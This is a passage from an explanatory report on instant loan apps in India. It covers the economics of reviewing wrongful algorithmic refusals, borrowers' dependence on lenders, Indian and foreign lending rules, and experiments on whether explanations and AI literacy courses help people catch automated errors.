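The lender may lose money by reviewing every refusal. Suppose a review costs 60 rupees, and the lender earns 500 rupees on a repaid loan and loses 2,000 on an unpaid one. The 50 corrected refusals earn it 25,000 rupees, but the 12 new bad loans lose 24,000 and the reviews cost 20,400. The lender is 19,400 rupees worse off, or about 29 rupees for each of the 660 loans it originally approved. The 50 borrowers gain 100,000 rupees in total.

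The lender could review only its refusals of first-time borrowers, which are wrong more often. It would correct 30 wrongful refusals and lose about 3,000 rupees overall, or less than five rupees per loan. Better-targeted reviews might be profitable. But borrowers receive most of the benefit either way, so a lender that cares only about profit will do fewer reviews than would be best for everyone.

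Slower access is a serious objection to checks on people the app would have approved, since they came for money within minutes. The objection is much weaker against reviewing refusals, because applicants the model approves still get the money at once and those it refuses would otherwise get nothing. The lender can therefore take time over refusals while approving most loans quickly, and delay approval only for larger repeat loans or when there are clear signs that the applicant cannot afford the debt.

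Putting people back into the decision could also bring back bribery and favouritism. Some Indian interviewees in Kapania and colleagues' study saw human oversight of AI as interference, but they accepted human help before or after the decision. A lender could respect this by having staff help applicants with the form and review refusals, but not overturn approvals. Reviewers could still do favours, but they couldn't threaten to take away a loan the model had approved.

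Asking for a bribe is harder when the reviewer doesn't know who the applicant is. The Chinese lender assigns applications to officers at random and makes them write down their reasons, but the officers still meet the applicants, which is how they learn facts that a database lacks. A lender could have one employee call the applicant and record the answers, and another decide without seeing a name, home town or phone number. This would protect against favouritism but make each review more expensive.

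Incentives matter as well. RAND's *Your New Teammate Is a Machine. Are You Ready?* (2025) describes a health care study in which people followed automated advice less blindly when they were accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. In July 2024, the Chinese lender began to count the quality of approved loans in its officers' evaluations. After that, personal ties and sales targets did less damage, but fatigue and distrust of the algorithm did more. Officers judged only on defaults have a reason to refuse any doubtful applicant, so reviewers of loan-app refusals should also be accountable for the good borrowers they turn away.

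Finally, a lender that fixes its app's mistakes without telling borrowers may lead them to believe that loan apps don't make any. They could then trust a competitor's app that has no safeguards just as much. When a reviewer reverses a refusal, the lender should therefore tell the borrower that the program was wrong and a person corrected it.

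## The view that the relation between lender and borrower has to change

Most of the safeguards described so far cost the lender money, and a lender whose customers never complain has little reason to pay for them. Ramesh and colleagues want designers to plan for failure, but they mainly argue that borrowers who feel grateful to a lender and have nowhere else to borrow will not hold it to account, even when it treats them badly. If so, better information will change little unless borrowers also gain some power over the lender.

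### What borrowers felt they owed

Ramesh and colleagues interviewed 16 men and 13 women, mostly from the southern states of Karnataka and Tamil Nadu, by video or phone. They looked for people who had used an instant loan app in the previous two years, and recruited them through a research agency and earlier participants. The group included drivers, tailors, cooks, carpenters and small business owners. Ten had middle incomes and 19 had lower incomes. Sixteen were supporting households of four or five people on reduced pay or none, and a few had sold or pawned the things they earned a living with.

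For these people, the apps compared well with the alternatives. Banks wanted guarantors, birth certificates and proof of assets, which several didn't have. One borrower complained that bank staff would blame a server problem and tell customers to come back the next day. Another had paid a local moneylender 500 rupees for a one-month loan of 2,000 and endured harassment. An app later gave the same borrower three months to repay and charged 300 rupees in interest. A mother who asked relatives for help with school fees was hurt when they suggested moving her child to a free government school.

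Several participants called the app a friend in need. One man, whose business had been in trouble, felt that he still owed the company something. He would not recommend the app to anyone unwilling to pay its high fees, because the fees paid its staff's salaries. He already knew about the fees, so stating the cost more clearly would probably not have changed his mind. Almost all the participants believed that a borrower must repay a loan whatever its terms, and they often described default as cheating the lender.

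Participants also treated access to their phones as a test of honesty. One reasoned that only a person who meant to cheat had anything to fear. A woman who worried about hackers compared the app's requests to pawning gold and concluded that "digitally we have to pledge all our information". Unlike a pawnbroker, who returns the gold, a lender can keep a copy of the data after the borrower repays. Some participants were still getting advertisements months after they had stopped using an app.

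Some borrowers recognized the lender's tactics. One who owed 10,000 rupees noticed that the app was offering a limit of 200,000, and suspected that the offer was meant to speed up repayment. But few openly criticized the lenders, even among those who knew how badly some lenders behaved.

Some participants had borrowed from abusive lenders, who pursued debts as small as 2,000 rupees. Collectors called repeatedly, threatened legal action, visited homes and messaged the borrower's contacts. Lenders went through contact lists to guess who was close to the borrower, and sometimes guessed wrong. One man lost friends and his job after a lender sent his photograph and details of his debt to people he knew. He told nobody how distressed he was, and at one point attempted suicide. Ramesh and colleagues also cite press reports linking such harassment to deaths.

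The damage from unexplained refusals was harder to see. Like the woman who put her refusal down to a typing mistake, other participants blamed their own lack of skill. Shame made participants less likely to tell friends or ask for help, so they had little chance of finding out that the same thing had happened to others. Another participant gave up on loan apps, saying that "this gate had closed for me".

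### Why information may not lead to complaints

Ramesh and colleagues use a theory of accountability in which a company explains what its system did, and the people affected judge the explanation and may impose consequences. Transparency rules cover only the company's part. Ramesh and colleagues accept that such rules have worked in the United States, where audits of facial recognition led to public campaigns and then regulation. But journalists, lawmakers and an angry public supported those audits.

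The loan-app borrowers mostly did not think it was their place to judge the app. One, who believed that it ignored caste, religion and skin colour, pointed out that it lent money when everyone else had turned away and concluded, "So, we cannot find fault with the app."

Dependence can silence people who feel no gratitude at all. The earlier calculation compared the expected benefit of contesting a refusal, p × r × b, with its cost, c. Suppose the applicant also fears that the lender will punish a complaint. Let s be the chance of losing access to future loans and V the value of those loans. Contesting then pays only when

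p × r × b > c + s × V.

As before, a review corrects half of the wrong refusals (r), the loan is worth 2,000 rupees (b) and contesting costs 100 rupees. A 10% chance of losing future loans worth 5,000 rupees (V) raises the expected cost of contesting from 100 to 600 rupees. The applicant should then contest only if the refusal is more than 60% likely to be wrong. Even first-time borrowers, whose refusals are wrong 40% of the time in the invented example, would do better not to contest. If another lender offers the same loans on the same terms, V falls to almost nothing and the threshold returns to 10%.

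Information still has some value in this calculation because applicants may be wrong to fear punishment. In the sample onboarding guide, the lender promises that asking for a review will not harm the next application, and an applicant who believes this can set s to zero. But because the promise comes from the lender, applicants have more reason to believe it if a regulator can fine a lender that breaks it.

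The interviews can't show how much of the silence comes from gratitude, from dependence or from ignorance of the system's errors. A researcher could separate dependence from ignorance by telling a random half of refused applicants how often refusals are wrong, then comparing the effect on people who have another lender with the effect on people who don't. If the information led only people with another lender to ask for reviews, that would be good evidence for the power argument. If it increased requests equally in both groups, correcting expectations would look more useful than Ramesh and colleagues suppose.

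### Remedies for groups of borrowers

Since one poor borrower has little influence over a lender, Ramesh and colleagues propose online spaces where borrowers can compare experiences anonymously. They model these on Protibadi, a system for mobilising support against sexual harassment in Bangladesh, and Turkopticon, designed to give Amazon Mechanical Turk workers more power over the people who hire them. Anonymity would help with the shame that keeps borrowers from talking to friends, and would make it harder for a lender to punish anyone.

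A group of borrowers can also detect patterns that no single borrower can. One woman in the study suspected that apps offered men more, so she borrowed through her husband's phone and advised a friend to do the same, but she couldn't test her suspicion alone. Suppose 50 couples in which both partners earn about the same compare their offers, and the husband's is higher in 35 cases. If the app treated men and women alike, a result at least that favourable to husbands would occur only about three times in a thousand. The organisers should recruit the couples before they apply for loans, because people with a grievance are more likely to post about their offers.

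A comparison like this takes some skill, so Ramesh and colleagues want companies and governments to work with civil society groups on tools for consumer advocates. They point to the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit from the American Civil Liberties Union in Washington State. An advocate could also file one complaint for hundreds of applicants, which would spread the cost and keep individual names out of the complaint. None of these proposals has been tried on loan apps in the study.

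Ramesh and colleagues also want borrowers to help decide which harms developers measure. Researchers who study algorithmic harm have concentrated on bias and discrimination, but these borrowers worried more about data leaks, gossip and damage to their reputation. A lender that followed this advice would track how many of a borrower's relatives its collectors had called, as well as its model's error rates.

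Asking borrowers can also miss some harms, though. The participants weren't much troubled by discrimination, but it may still have harmed them. If a woman takes a loan in her husband's name, he gets the repayment record, and she still has no credit history when she next applies for herself. Developers would need to measure both the harms that borrowers report and those that appear only when groups are compared.

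### Duties on lenders in India

Borrowers who organise can embarrass a lender, but they can't hold it accountable unless the law gives them rights they can enforce. When Ramesh and colleagues did their interviews, Indian law gave borrowers few such rights. According to their paper, the Reserve Bank of India had given instant loan apps hardly any attention until December 2020.

The Reserve Bank of India has since written detailed rules. Its *Digital Lending Directions* (2025), issued in May 2025, covered banks and other regulated lenders. Its *Credit Facilities Directions* (2025), last updated in July 2026, contain nearly the same rules for the non-bank lenders behind many loan apps. The table compares these rules with what the borrowers described.

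| Borrowers' experience | Rule for non-bank lenders | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| The app read contacts, photos and other data | No access to files, contacts or call logs; camera, microphone and location once only, for signing up and checking identity | The rule does not mention text messages by name |
| Fees came out of the loan before payout | A statement of key facts, including the yearly cost | No cap on the cost in the digital lending rules |
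| The app raised the credit limit by itself | No increase unless the borrower asks and the lender evaluates the request | The app can still invite the borrower to ask |
| The borrower accepted a loan in a hurry | At least one day to cancel without a penalty | The lender may keep a "reasonable" processing fee |
| Borrowers felt ashamed of bad experiences and were less likely to seek help | A named complaints officer, and the ombudsman if the lender rejects the complaint or does not reply within 30 days | The borrower has to complain first, and some loans fall due after 15 days |
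| The app refused without giving a reason | No right to an explanation or human review in the digital lending rules | The applicant still has to guess |

Lenders have to state the yearly cost as an annual percentage rate, which a Reserve Bank of India (2025) draft defines as interest plus all other charges. In the earlier example, the borrower receives 3,750 rupees and repays 5,750, so the loan costs 2,000 rupees, or 53% of the money received. If the loan runs for three months, that is about 213% a year before compounding, although the lender could describe the interest as 15%.

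The right to cancel gives borrowers less protection than it appears to. A borrower who has spent the money on food can't return it the next day. If the lender treated the whole deduction of 1,250 rupees as a processing fee, cancelling would cost the borrower a third of the money received, so the value of the right depends heavily on what fee the central bank considers reasonable.

A separate set of rules, the Reserve Bank of India's *Responsible Business Conduct Third Amendment Directions* (2026), forbids debt collectors to harass a borrower's relatives, friends or colleagues, or to post personal details on social media. Collectors may call only between 8 a.m. and 7 p.m. unless the borrower agrees to another time, and the lender must record the calls and keep the recordings for six months. The lender must also have a policy for compensating borrowers who lose money because collectors broke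 the rules. The directions take effect on 1 January 2027 and replace earlier instructions on debt collection.

Rules don't guarantee that lenders follow them. *RBI seeks NBFC feedback on revolving credit rules* (Sen, 2026) reports that in August the central bank was still urging lenders to comply with the digital lending rules and handle complaints better.

### Rights to explanation and review elsewhere

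The main gap in India's digital lending rules is protection for applicants whom a lender refuses. Kenya's Data Protection Act of 2019 gives them more protection. An organisation that makes a significant decision about someone by purely automated means must notify that person, who can then ask for reconsideration. Kenya's central bank also began licensing digital lenders in 2022, and its regulations forbid them to use a borrower's phone book to message other people about a missed payment. India bans lenders from collecting contacts at all, which is easier to check because a tester can see which permissions an app requests.

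The European Union's rules are the most detailed. A new consumer credit directive applies from 20 November 2026, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Published in OJ CCD II* (2023). If a lender assesses an applicant's creditworthiness by automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask for a person to step in. According to Mondaq's *Consumer Credit Directive II*, this includes a clear explanation of the assessment, a chance for applicants to state their case, and a review of both the assessment and the lending decision. The lender must tell applicants about these rights. It also can't use social networks as a source of information about applicants, according to a European Parliament summary.

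A directive takes effect mainly through national laws, and some of these are late. Spain missed the November deadline for approving its reform, according to Qué!'s *Ley de crédito al consumo* (2026). An older right under EU data protection law also covers credit scores. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. Without this ruling, a lender could claim that it made the decision itself and that the agency only supplied a number.

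In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows automated decisions more widely than before but requires similar safeguards. People affected by a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement must be able to learn about it, comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene.

An Indian applicant with these rights would find it easier to contest a refusal and might have a better chance of success. But in each of these systems the applicant usually has to request a review. Someone who believes the refusal was correct, or who feels that questioning a lender is ungrateful, gets no benefit from that right. A lender that followed design for failure would review every refusal, which would help that person too. Neither the European nor the British rules require this.

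### What happened when a lender lost access to call records

Rules that protect borrowers may also reduce the number of people who can borrow. The best evidence comes from a large Indian lending app. In *When Privacy Protects but Excludes*, Agarwal, Ghosh and colleagues studied what happened on 1 January 2019, when Google stopped Android apps from collecting call records. The lender had used these records to map each borrower's family, friends and colleagues. Collectors could contact these people if a borrower fell behind, and knowing this encouraged borrowers to pay.

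The borrower who spoke of pledging information was therefore more accurate than she may have realised. Agarwal and colleagues call the borrower's relationships "social collateral". The lender told them it did not use information from these contacts to decide whom to approve, so the records were useful mainly for threatening borrowers.

Google's ban did not affect iPhones, so Agarwal and colleagues used iPhone users as a comparison group. They measured how outcomes changed for Android users after the ban and subtracted the change for iPhone users. They compared people who applied in the same month, from the same postal area and for the same purpose. Before the ban, the two groups had followed similar trends.

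| Outcome for Android users, relative to iPhone users | Estimated effect |
|---|---|
| Number of applications | Up 25.6% |
| Chance of approval | Down 16.4 percentage points |
| Default among approved borrowers | No significant change |
| Yearly interest rate | Up 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, from about 40% |

Applications rose once the app stopped taking people's call records, apparently because people valued their privacy, though some of the increase might have come from people who reapplied after a refusal. The lender became more selective because it had lost its means of pressuring borrowers. Approvals fell most among people with low incomes, younger people, first-time borrowers and members of disadvantaged castes. People with an established credit history were hardly affected.

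Total lending probably fell much less than the approval rate. About 66% of applicants in the sample got a loan. If that was the rate before the ban, it fell to about 50% afterwards. But the number of applicants rose by about 26%, so for every 66 loans made before the ban, roughly 62 would have been made after it. This is a rough calculation, and a first-time borrower whose place went to someone with a credit history was still worse off.

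Losing one loan also affected later borrowing. Agarwal and colleagues followed applicants through India's national credit records and found that the ban made them 2.2 percentage points less likely to have obtained any formal credit four years later. The average was 43%. For applicants whose result depended on the ban, they estimate that approval raised the likelihood by 13.7 points. This figure is larger because the ban changed the decision for only about 16 applicants in 100, and 2.2 divided by 0.16 is roughly 13.7.

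Agarwal and colleagues modeled borrowers' and lenders' choices to weigh privacy against access to credit. They estimated the value of keeping call records private at 14.3% of a month's income. For the average applicant, who earned about 43,000 rupees a month, this is about 6,100 rupees, more than half of the typical loan request of 10,000. The estimate seems high, and it depends on the assumption that privacy explains why applications rose while approvals fell.

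By the model's estimates, the ban increased borrowers' welfare by 0.53% overall and cut the lender's profits by 15%. Greater privacy directly adds 0.54 percentage points to welfare, while harder access to loans subtracts only 0.03. Even if privacy were worth a tenth of the estimate, it would outweigh that loss on average. But the loss falls on the people the lender no longer approves, while everyone gets the privacy. The calculation covers only borrowers and the lender, so it leaves out the benefit to relatives and colleagues, who no longer get calls about somebody else's debt.

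These results weaken the claim that stricter data rules simply harm the poor, since many of the lost loans had depended on a threat to involve the borrower's family. But they also show that a ban isn't enough to make lending fair. A regulator that bans one source of data could require lenders to accept others, such as bank records that the applicant chooses to share. It could also pay for test loans to first-time borrowers, to find out how many people who would repay are now rejected under the stricter model.

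The study is weaker evidence about new internet users than about loan-app customers in general, because about 86% of the applicants had been to college and only 10% were women. It also covers only one lender and one kind of data. India's current rules apply to every regulated lender, so a borrower refused a loan under them can't turn to a regulated competitor that still collects call logs.

### A pandemic sample and illegal apps

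The evidence for the power argument is thin. Twenty-nine interviews can show how gratitude and dependence work together, but not how common they are. All the participants had lost much of their income during the pandemic, when even people with savings had trouble borrowing. Someone who takes a small loan in an ordinary year, with several apps to choose from, may feel little gratitude to the lender.

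The interview setting may also have affected the answers. Several participants were delighted to take part because they hoped their thanks would reach the loan companies through the research. People who expect a lender to hear their answers have a reason to be polite. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that the lead interviewer's caste and class, which participants could infer from her name and dialect, may have influenced what participants said. Borrowers who had been through the worst harassment may have been unwilling to talk to a stranger.

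Illegal apps are a more practical difficulty. The Indian rules apply to lenders regulated by the central bank and to the companies that run apps for them. Mondaq's *RBI's Digital Lending Directions 2025* mentions a rise in unauthorised lending apps, whose owners have no licence that could be revoked. If legal lenders become more selective, some of the people they refuse may turn to these apps and face the treatment that the rules forbid. Agarwal and colleagues could not have detected this, because credit records cover only formal loans.

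Since 2025, regulated lenders have had to report their apps to the central bank, which publishes the list. In principle, borrowers can use it to check whether a legal lender backs an app. But the central bank doesn't verify what lenders submit, and someone who needs a shopkeeper's help to install an app is unlikely to check an official list first.

App stores may be better placed to act. In 2019 the Indian lender complied with Google's ban immediately because Google would otherwise have removed its app from the Play Store. Google could use the same power to remove new lending apps that are not on the central bank's list of apps reported by regulated lenders. This would not cover apps that people install from a link in a message.

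How much regulators and app stores need to do depends partly on how much applicants can do for themselves. The four views disagree about this because they assume different answers to three factual questions: whether explanations help people recognise a wrong decision, whether teaching them about AI does, and whether experience does. The usefulness of the new European rights also depends on the answers, since an applicant who reads a clear explanation and still can't tell that the refusal was wrong has no reason to ask for a review.

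## Whether explanations help applicants recognise a wrong decision

A lender that must explain a refusal can still choose what the explanation contains. In February 2025, Belton and colleagues published an experiment testing how much that choice matters. They asked 8,860 UK adults to imagine applying for a credit card and to accept or challenge the lender's decision in five invented cases.

### Five applications and four explanations

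In each case, participants saw a profile of the applicant, which they had to treat as true, and a message from the lender with its decision and an explanation. The lender used an algorithm to flag risky applications for its staff. Belton and colleagues warned participants that the algorithm could make errors and paid them for each correct answer.

| Applicant | Decision | Planted error |
|---|---|---|
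| No debts with collectors, no late payments, income £40,000 | Approved | None |
| Four debts with collectors, one late payment, 96% of credit limit in use | Refused | None |
| Same as the first applicant, but the lender's data wrongly show a debt with collectors | Refused | Wrong input data |
| One debt with collectors, income £180,000, 11% of credit limit in use | Refused | Reliance on one fact |
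| One late payment, income £280,000, 80% of credit limit in use | Refused | Income ignored |

The researchers used a simple model, built from the regulator's credit files, to decide which refusals were wrong. The model predicted whether someone would miss a payment in the next 12 months. A real lender might disagree with the model about the last applicant, who had paid off only 2% of their credit, so some participants who accepted that refusal may have had a good reason.

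Each participant got one of four kinds of explanation, chosen at random, for all five cases. The full data list showed six facts about the applicant, where each came from and the average for past applicants, but not which facts had mattered. The factor list showed only the facts the algorithm had used, how important each was, and whether it had raised or lowered the chance of approval. A combined table added the sources and averages to the factor list. The fourth explanation was the combined table plus the exact rule, such as rejecting anyone with a debt collection account opened in the past 24 months.

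### Which errors people caught

In every group, at least 93% of participants accepted each of the two sound decisions, but the groups differed in how they judged the wrong refusals. The figures below come from the group averages in the FCA's *Annex. Credit where credit is due* (2025).

| Correct judgements | Full data list | Factor list | Combined table | Combined table and rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
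| Wrong input data | 92% | 95% | 95% | 93% |
| Reliance on one fact | 77% | 71% | 71% | 59% |
| Income ignored | 51% | 40% | 37% | 31% |
| All five cases | 82% | 80% | 79% | 75% |

People with the full data list were slightly worse at noticing wrong data but much better at challenging faulty logic. Showing people the rule made them do worse on all three errors. Among people with the combined table, 71% of those who didn't see the rule challenged the refusal that relied on one fact, compared with 59% of those who did.

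Participants didn't notice that the extra information was hurting them. Of those with the full data list, 72% felt confident about disagreeing with a decision they thought was wrong, four to six percentage points below the other groups. Only 62% of the full-list group thought they had enough information, compared with 79% of those who saw the rule. The rule group made the most mistakes, so a lender that chose the explanation customers most often found sufficient would have chosen the worst of the four.

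Knowing which facts mattered didn't help people judge the decisions either. About 67% of the full-list group could pick out the change most likely to get a refused applicant approved, compared with more than 80% in each of the other groups. Yet the other groups were less likely than the full-list group to object when the algorithm relied on the wrong facts.

To contest a decision, applicants also have to say what is wrong with it. The lender's message said that it would reconsider only if the applicant gave a valid reason, so the researchers asked everyone who challenged a decision to pick a reason from a list. In the ignored-income case, 61% of challengers who saw the full data list picked the right reason, compared with 44% of those who saw the rule. Multiplying these figures by the share of each group that challenged the refusal gives 31% and 14% who both challenged it and picked the right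 reason. Real applicants would have to think of the reason themselves.

If all 100 wrongful rejections in the invented loan example resemble the ignored-income case, these rates mean that 51 people shown the full data list would challenge the refusal. Reviews that correct half of the errors would get about 26 of them a loan. With the rule, 31 would challenge and about 16 would get a loan. If the lender considered only challenges that gave the right reason, about 16 people would get a loan with the list and about 7 with the rule. Reviewing every refusal would correct 50, whichever explanation the lender used.

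### Why more explanation led to fewer challenges

Belton and colleagues offer two hypotheses. Extra information may make errors harder to see, and people who know how the algorithm works may check whether it followed its own logic but stop asking whether that logic makes sense.

The amount of information could explain the results for wrong data. The full data list was a table with 18 entries besides the row labels, while the factor list had three, so the false debt was easy to spot in the factor list. But the amount of information can't explain the results for faulty logic. In the ignored-income case, people shown the factor list did worse, even though it had 12 entries and the full list had 18.

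The effect of showing the rule fits the idea that people check whether the lender followed its own logic. The rule was to reject anyone who had a debt with collectors, and the applicant with an income of £180,000 had one, so a participant who checked would find that the lender had followed its rule. The rule added only one sentence to the table, so the extra reading is unlikely to explain a drop of 12 percentage points.

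People with the full data list may have done better simply because it gave them a useful comparison and a hint. Everyone could see the income in the applicant's profile, but only the full list showed it next to the average for past applicants, £43,166. The list's introduction also mentioned that the algorithm did not always consider all the information shown, which comes close to describing the ignored-income error. People with the list don't seem to have become more suspicious in general, since they accepted the sound refusal as often as the others. But the applicant in that case had four debts with collectors, so almost anyone would have accepted the refusal.

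A new experiment could separate these explanations by varying the length of the table and the presence of the rule independently. If the amount of information matters most, a longer table should make every error harder to catch, with or without the rule. If people are checking for compliance, the rule should reduce challenges to faulty logic even when the table is short, but an irrelevant sentence of the same length should not. Some participants should also see the rule together with the average income and the hint. If they did as well as people who saw the full data list, the comparison and the hint would probably explain why the full-list group did well.

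### An earlier experiment with apartment prices

Showing people how a model works had already made errors harder to catch in another setting. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people in the United States estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some participants saw only the model's prediction, while others saw the same prediction along with how much the model added for each bathroom or square foot.

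One test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. Because the model added $350,000 for each bathroom, it priced the apartment at $1.5 million, far too high. People who could see how the model worked gave estimates closer to this price than people who could not. Those who saw a simple two-factor model were better at guessing its predictions, but they did not use those predictions any better on ordinary apartments.

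The result held in a second experiment with lower prices, but not in a third, where participants estimated every price themselves before they saw the model. In the fourth, some participants got a message in red pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. These participants corrected the model more, and seeing how it worked no longer made a difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the visible details distracted people from the odd apartment.

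A lender could try both remedies. Before showing any explanation, it could ask a refused applicant about their earnings and debts and whether they would have approved the loan. It could also point out what is unusual about the case, such as an income four times the average. However, if its software can recognise an unusual application, the lender could send it straight to a reviewer.

### What an explanation can prove

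An applicant who notices something odd may still lack good grounds for a challenge. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) examines three common types of explanation. A counterfactual describes a small change that would have reversed the decision. A method called LIME estimates which facts pushed the model's prediction up or down for people similar to the applicant. An anchor is a set of facts that is almost always enough to produce the same decision in similar cases.

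LIME might show that asking for a larger loan would have improved someone's chances, which the applicant may rightly find absurd. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that such a conflict with common sense shows only that the model is wrong somewhere among similar cases. The refusal of this applicant could still be correct, and since most models make errors somewhere, the lender has little reason to change its decision.

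They recommend giving applicants other kinds of evidence, such as whether equally good models disagree about them. A lender could have trained many models on the same data that perform about as well as the one it uses. If 30 out of 100 such models would approve the applicant and 70 would refuse, a model chosen at random from the group has at least a 30% chance of making a decision that the applicant's data don't justify. This differs from the chance that the applicant would have repaid, since a lender with a high cut-off deliberately refuses some people who would probably repay.

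Errors in the data are easier to demonstrate. Freiesleben and colleagues want lenders to tell applicants what information they used and let them try the model with corrected values. In the FCA experiment, an applicant could have changed the number of debts with collectors from one to zero and seen the refusal change to an approval. The applicant would then only need to prove that the debt did not exist.

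The remaining kind of evidence is a fact that the model did not consider and that should reverse its decision. A borrower whose bank messages show no salary might have a signed contract for a job that starts next week. No explanation of the model would reveal this, so the lender has to ask applicants for such facts.

These proposals are hard to apply to instant loan apps. A list of six facts fits on a phone screen, but one Indian credit firm claimed to use more than 10,000 data points. Listing only the dozen most important would be easier to read, but the result would be a factor list, with the weaknesses Belton and colleagues found. Applicants also can't easily judge whether their phone's memory should count against them, whereas they know whether they have an unpaid debt.

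Counterfactuals may be hard to follow too. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people assessed loan applications with an AI's help, and counterfactual explanations generally reduced their understanding of what was on the screen. Twelve participants found explanations in the form of rules useful and easy to understand, while another twelve found them hard to understand and missed the reasoning behind the rules.

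### Explanations for people with low literacy

Researchers have rarely tested explanations on people who have low literacy or have just started using smartphones. A 2022 review, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) from a user perspective*, found no study of how to present explanations to people with low literacy.

In *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (2024), Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues later studied explanations with 35 community health workers in rural Uttar Pradesh. Thirteen had left education after middle school, and nine used a basic phone instead of a smartphone. Each woman photographed a yellow-coloured baby doll with a tablet, and a mock app diagnosed jaundice. She then saw two picture explanations, simplified versions of LIME and a similar method, SHAP. Highlights showed which parts of the photograph had influenced the diagnosis. The team had replaced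 the usual red highlights with another colour because public health messages use red to mean danger.

All 35 participants struggled with the explanations. They tended to read the highlighted areas as the parts of the baby that had jaundice, although they knew jaundice affects the whole body. Some thought a row of pictures showed one baby getting sicker, when the pictures compared possible diagnoses. A loan applicant might make a similar mistake with a list of factors. Someone who reads that a late payment lowered their chance of approval may take it as a judgement on their character, when it only describes what the model used.

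Most of the women already trusted the app, and the explanations strengthened that trust. They had worked in health care for an average of 14 years, but when an explanation contradicted what they knew, they began to doubt their own knowledge. One said that "a machine can never be wrong". The women wanted explanations, partly to learn from them and partly to persuade families to take a diagnosis seriously, but one thought the app should include them only if people could understand them.

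These interviews show that people can misread an explanation and trust a system more as a result. Okolo and colleagues did not deliberately include wrong diagnoses or compare the women with a group that saw no explanation, so we can't tell from the interviews whether the explanations made errors harder to catch.

### Would new internet users do worse?

The FCA experiment did include deliberate errors, but its participants were much better placed to catch and challenge them than most people who apply for a loan on a phone. They came from an online research panel, so they were used to reading instructions and tables on a screen. They knew that the algorithm could be wrong, could earn money by catching its mistakes, and could challenge a decision with a click. Three of the four refusals they saw were wrong, compared with 29% in the invented loan example. Even so, about half of the people given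 the best explanation did not notice that the algorithm had ignored income.

A new internet user who assumes a machine is always right has less reason to look for an error. Someone who reads slowly may not get through the table, and someone who fears losing access to credit may accept a refusal they know is wrong. But new users could also do better in some ways. Real applicants know their own finances and have more at stake than a panel member with an invented profile. If people in the experiment did worse because they followed the algorithm's rule, someone who couldn't understand the rule might rely on their own judgement instead. New users would probably catch fewer errors overall, but nobody has given them this test.

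The experiment also had no group that was refused without any explanation, so it shows that some explanations are worse than others, but not that even the full data list is better than none. Showing people the exact rule may also be more useful than these results suggest, because applicants aren't the only ones who could use it. A consumer group with time to study the rule could object that it rejects everyone with a single debt, whatever their income. Lenders could give the rule to regulators and consumer groups, and give applicants a short list of their data and ask what is missing.

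Researchers could repeat the test with people who have been online for less than two years, using recorded speech in their own language and loans of a familiar size. A random half should get no warning about errors, as in a real app, and some participants should get a refusal with no explanation. With about 200 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap as large as the one between the full data list and the combined table in the ignored-income case.

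## Whether AI literacy programmes change how people rely on AI

A lender's explanation can help with only one decision, while AI literacy programmes give people general knowledge they can use with another loan app, a chatbot or a job application. Governments, schools and technology companies run these programmes, which have different aims and often combine several.

Some programmes teach people about AI, for example that a credit model learns from the records of past borrowers. Others encourage people to use AI more, so that they don't miss its benefits. A programme can also try to improve people's judgement about when to rely on AI, which matters most if they trust it too much. A borrower could pass a quiz about machine learning and install three loan apps, yet still accept a wrongful loan refusal without question.

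*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, says people rely on AI appropriately when they can tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act on the difference. For loan applicants, this means contesting wrongful refusals more often than justified ones, so testing whether a course improves their judgement requires measuring both rates. If the course doubles both, it has made applicants more suspicious but no better at telling which refusals are wrong.

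*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on different ways of displaying AI advice, shows that measuring only how often people follow correct advice can mislead. With a richer display, participants followed 77.4% of the AI's correct advice, up from 67.8%, but they also followed 64.6% of its wrong advice, up from 56.2%.

### Programmes for new internet users in India

India has run some of the largest courses for people new to the internet. The government's rural digital literacy scheme, PMGDISHA, ran from 2017 to 2024 and offered 20 hours of lessons to one member of each household. Learners practised using a device, browsing, sending email, making digital payments and finding government services. By the end, the government had counted 63.9 million people trained, about three-quarters of whom had passed a test for a certificate.

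In 2015, Google and the charity Tata Trusts started Internet Saathi, which trained village women to teach other women how to use the internet. The organisers say it reached more than 30 million women. The programme did not teach them how to judge automated decisions.

A newer government course, YUVA AI for All, is about AI itself. It is free, takes four and a half hours online and covers what AI is, how people can use it and how to use it responsibly. The government launched it in November 2025 with a target of 10 million learners. Because it is online, it will probably miss many people who find a screen full of text difficult.

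AI literacy programmes mainly report how many people took part and how many certificates they issued. These counts don't measure whether people who finished a course became more likely to question an automated system's wrongful refusal. Researchers can only learn this by observing what people do when an AI is wrong, and the trials that have done so mostly involve pupils, students and online volunteers in richer countries.

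### A short text for Estonian pupils

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short text on 36 Estonian pupils aged 18 and 19. Nineteen, chosen at random, read about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well, and saw screenshots of real mistakes. This took them 4.3 minutes on average. The other 17 read only a brief introduction. All the pupils then worked on eight maths puzzles, each with an answer from ChatGPT that they could use or reject. Four of the answers were wrong.

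| | Full text | Introduction only |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers adopted | 48.7% | 55.9% |
| Correct answers ignored | 36.8% | 19.1% |

Across both groups, pupils adopted 52.1% of the wrong answers. The groups did not differ statistically significantly in how often they adopted wrong answers, but they did for correct answers. Pupils who read only the introduction rejected wrong answers 25 percentage points more often than correct ones, compared with 14 points for those who read the full text. The text seems to have made pupils warier of ChatGPT without helping them spot its mistakes.

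The trial had so few pupils that it could easily have missed a useful effect. A 95% confidence interval calculated from the published averages runs from a 27-percentage-point fall to a 13-point rise in the rate at which pupils adopted wrong answers.

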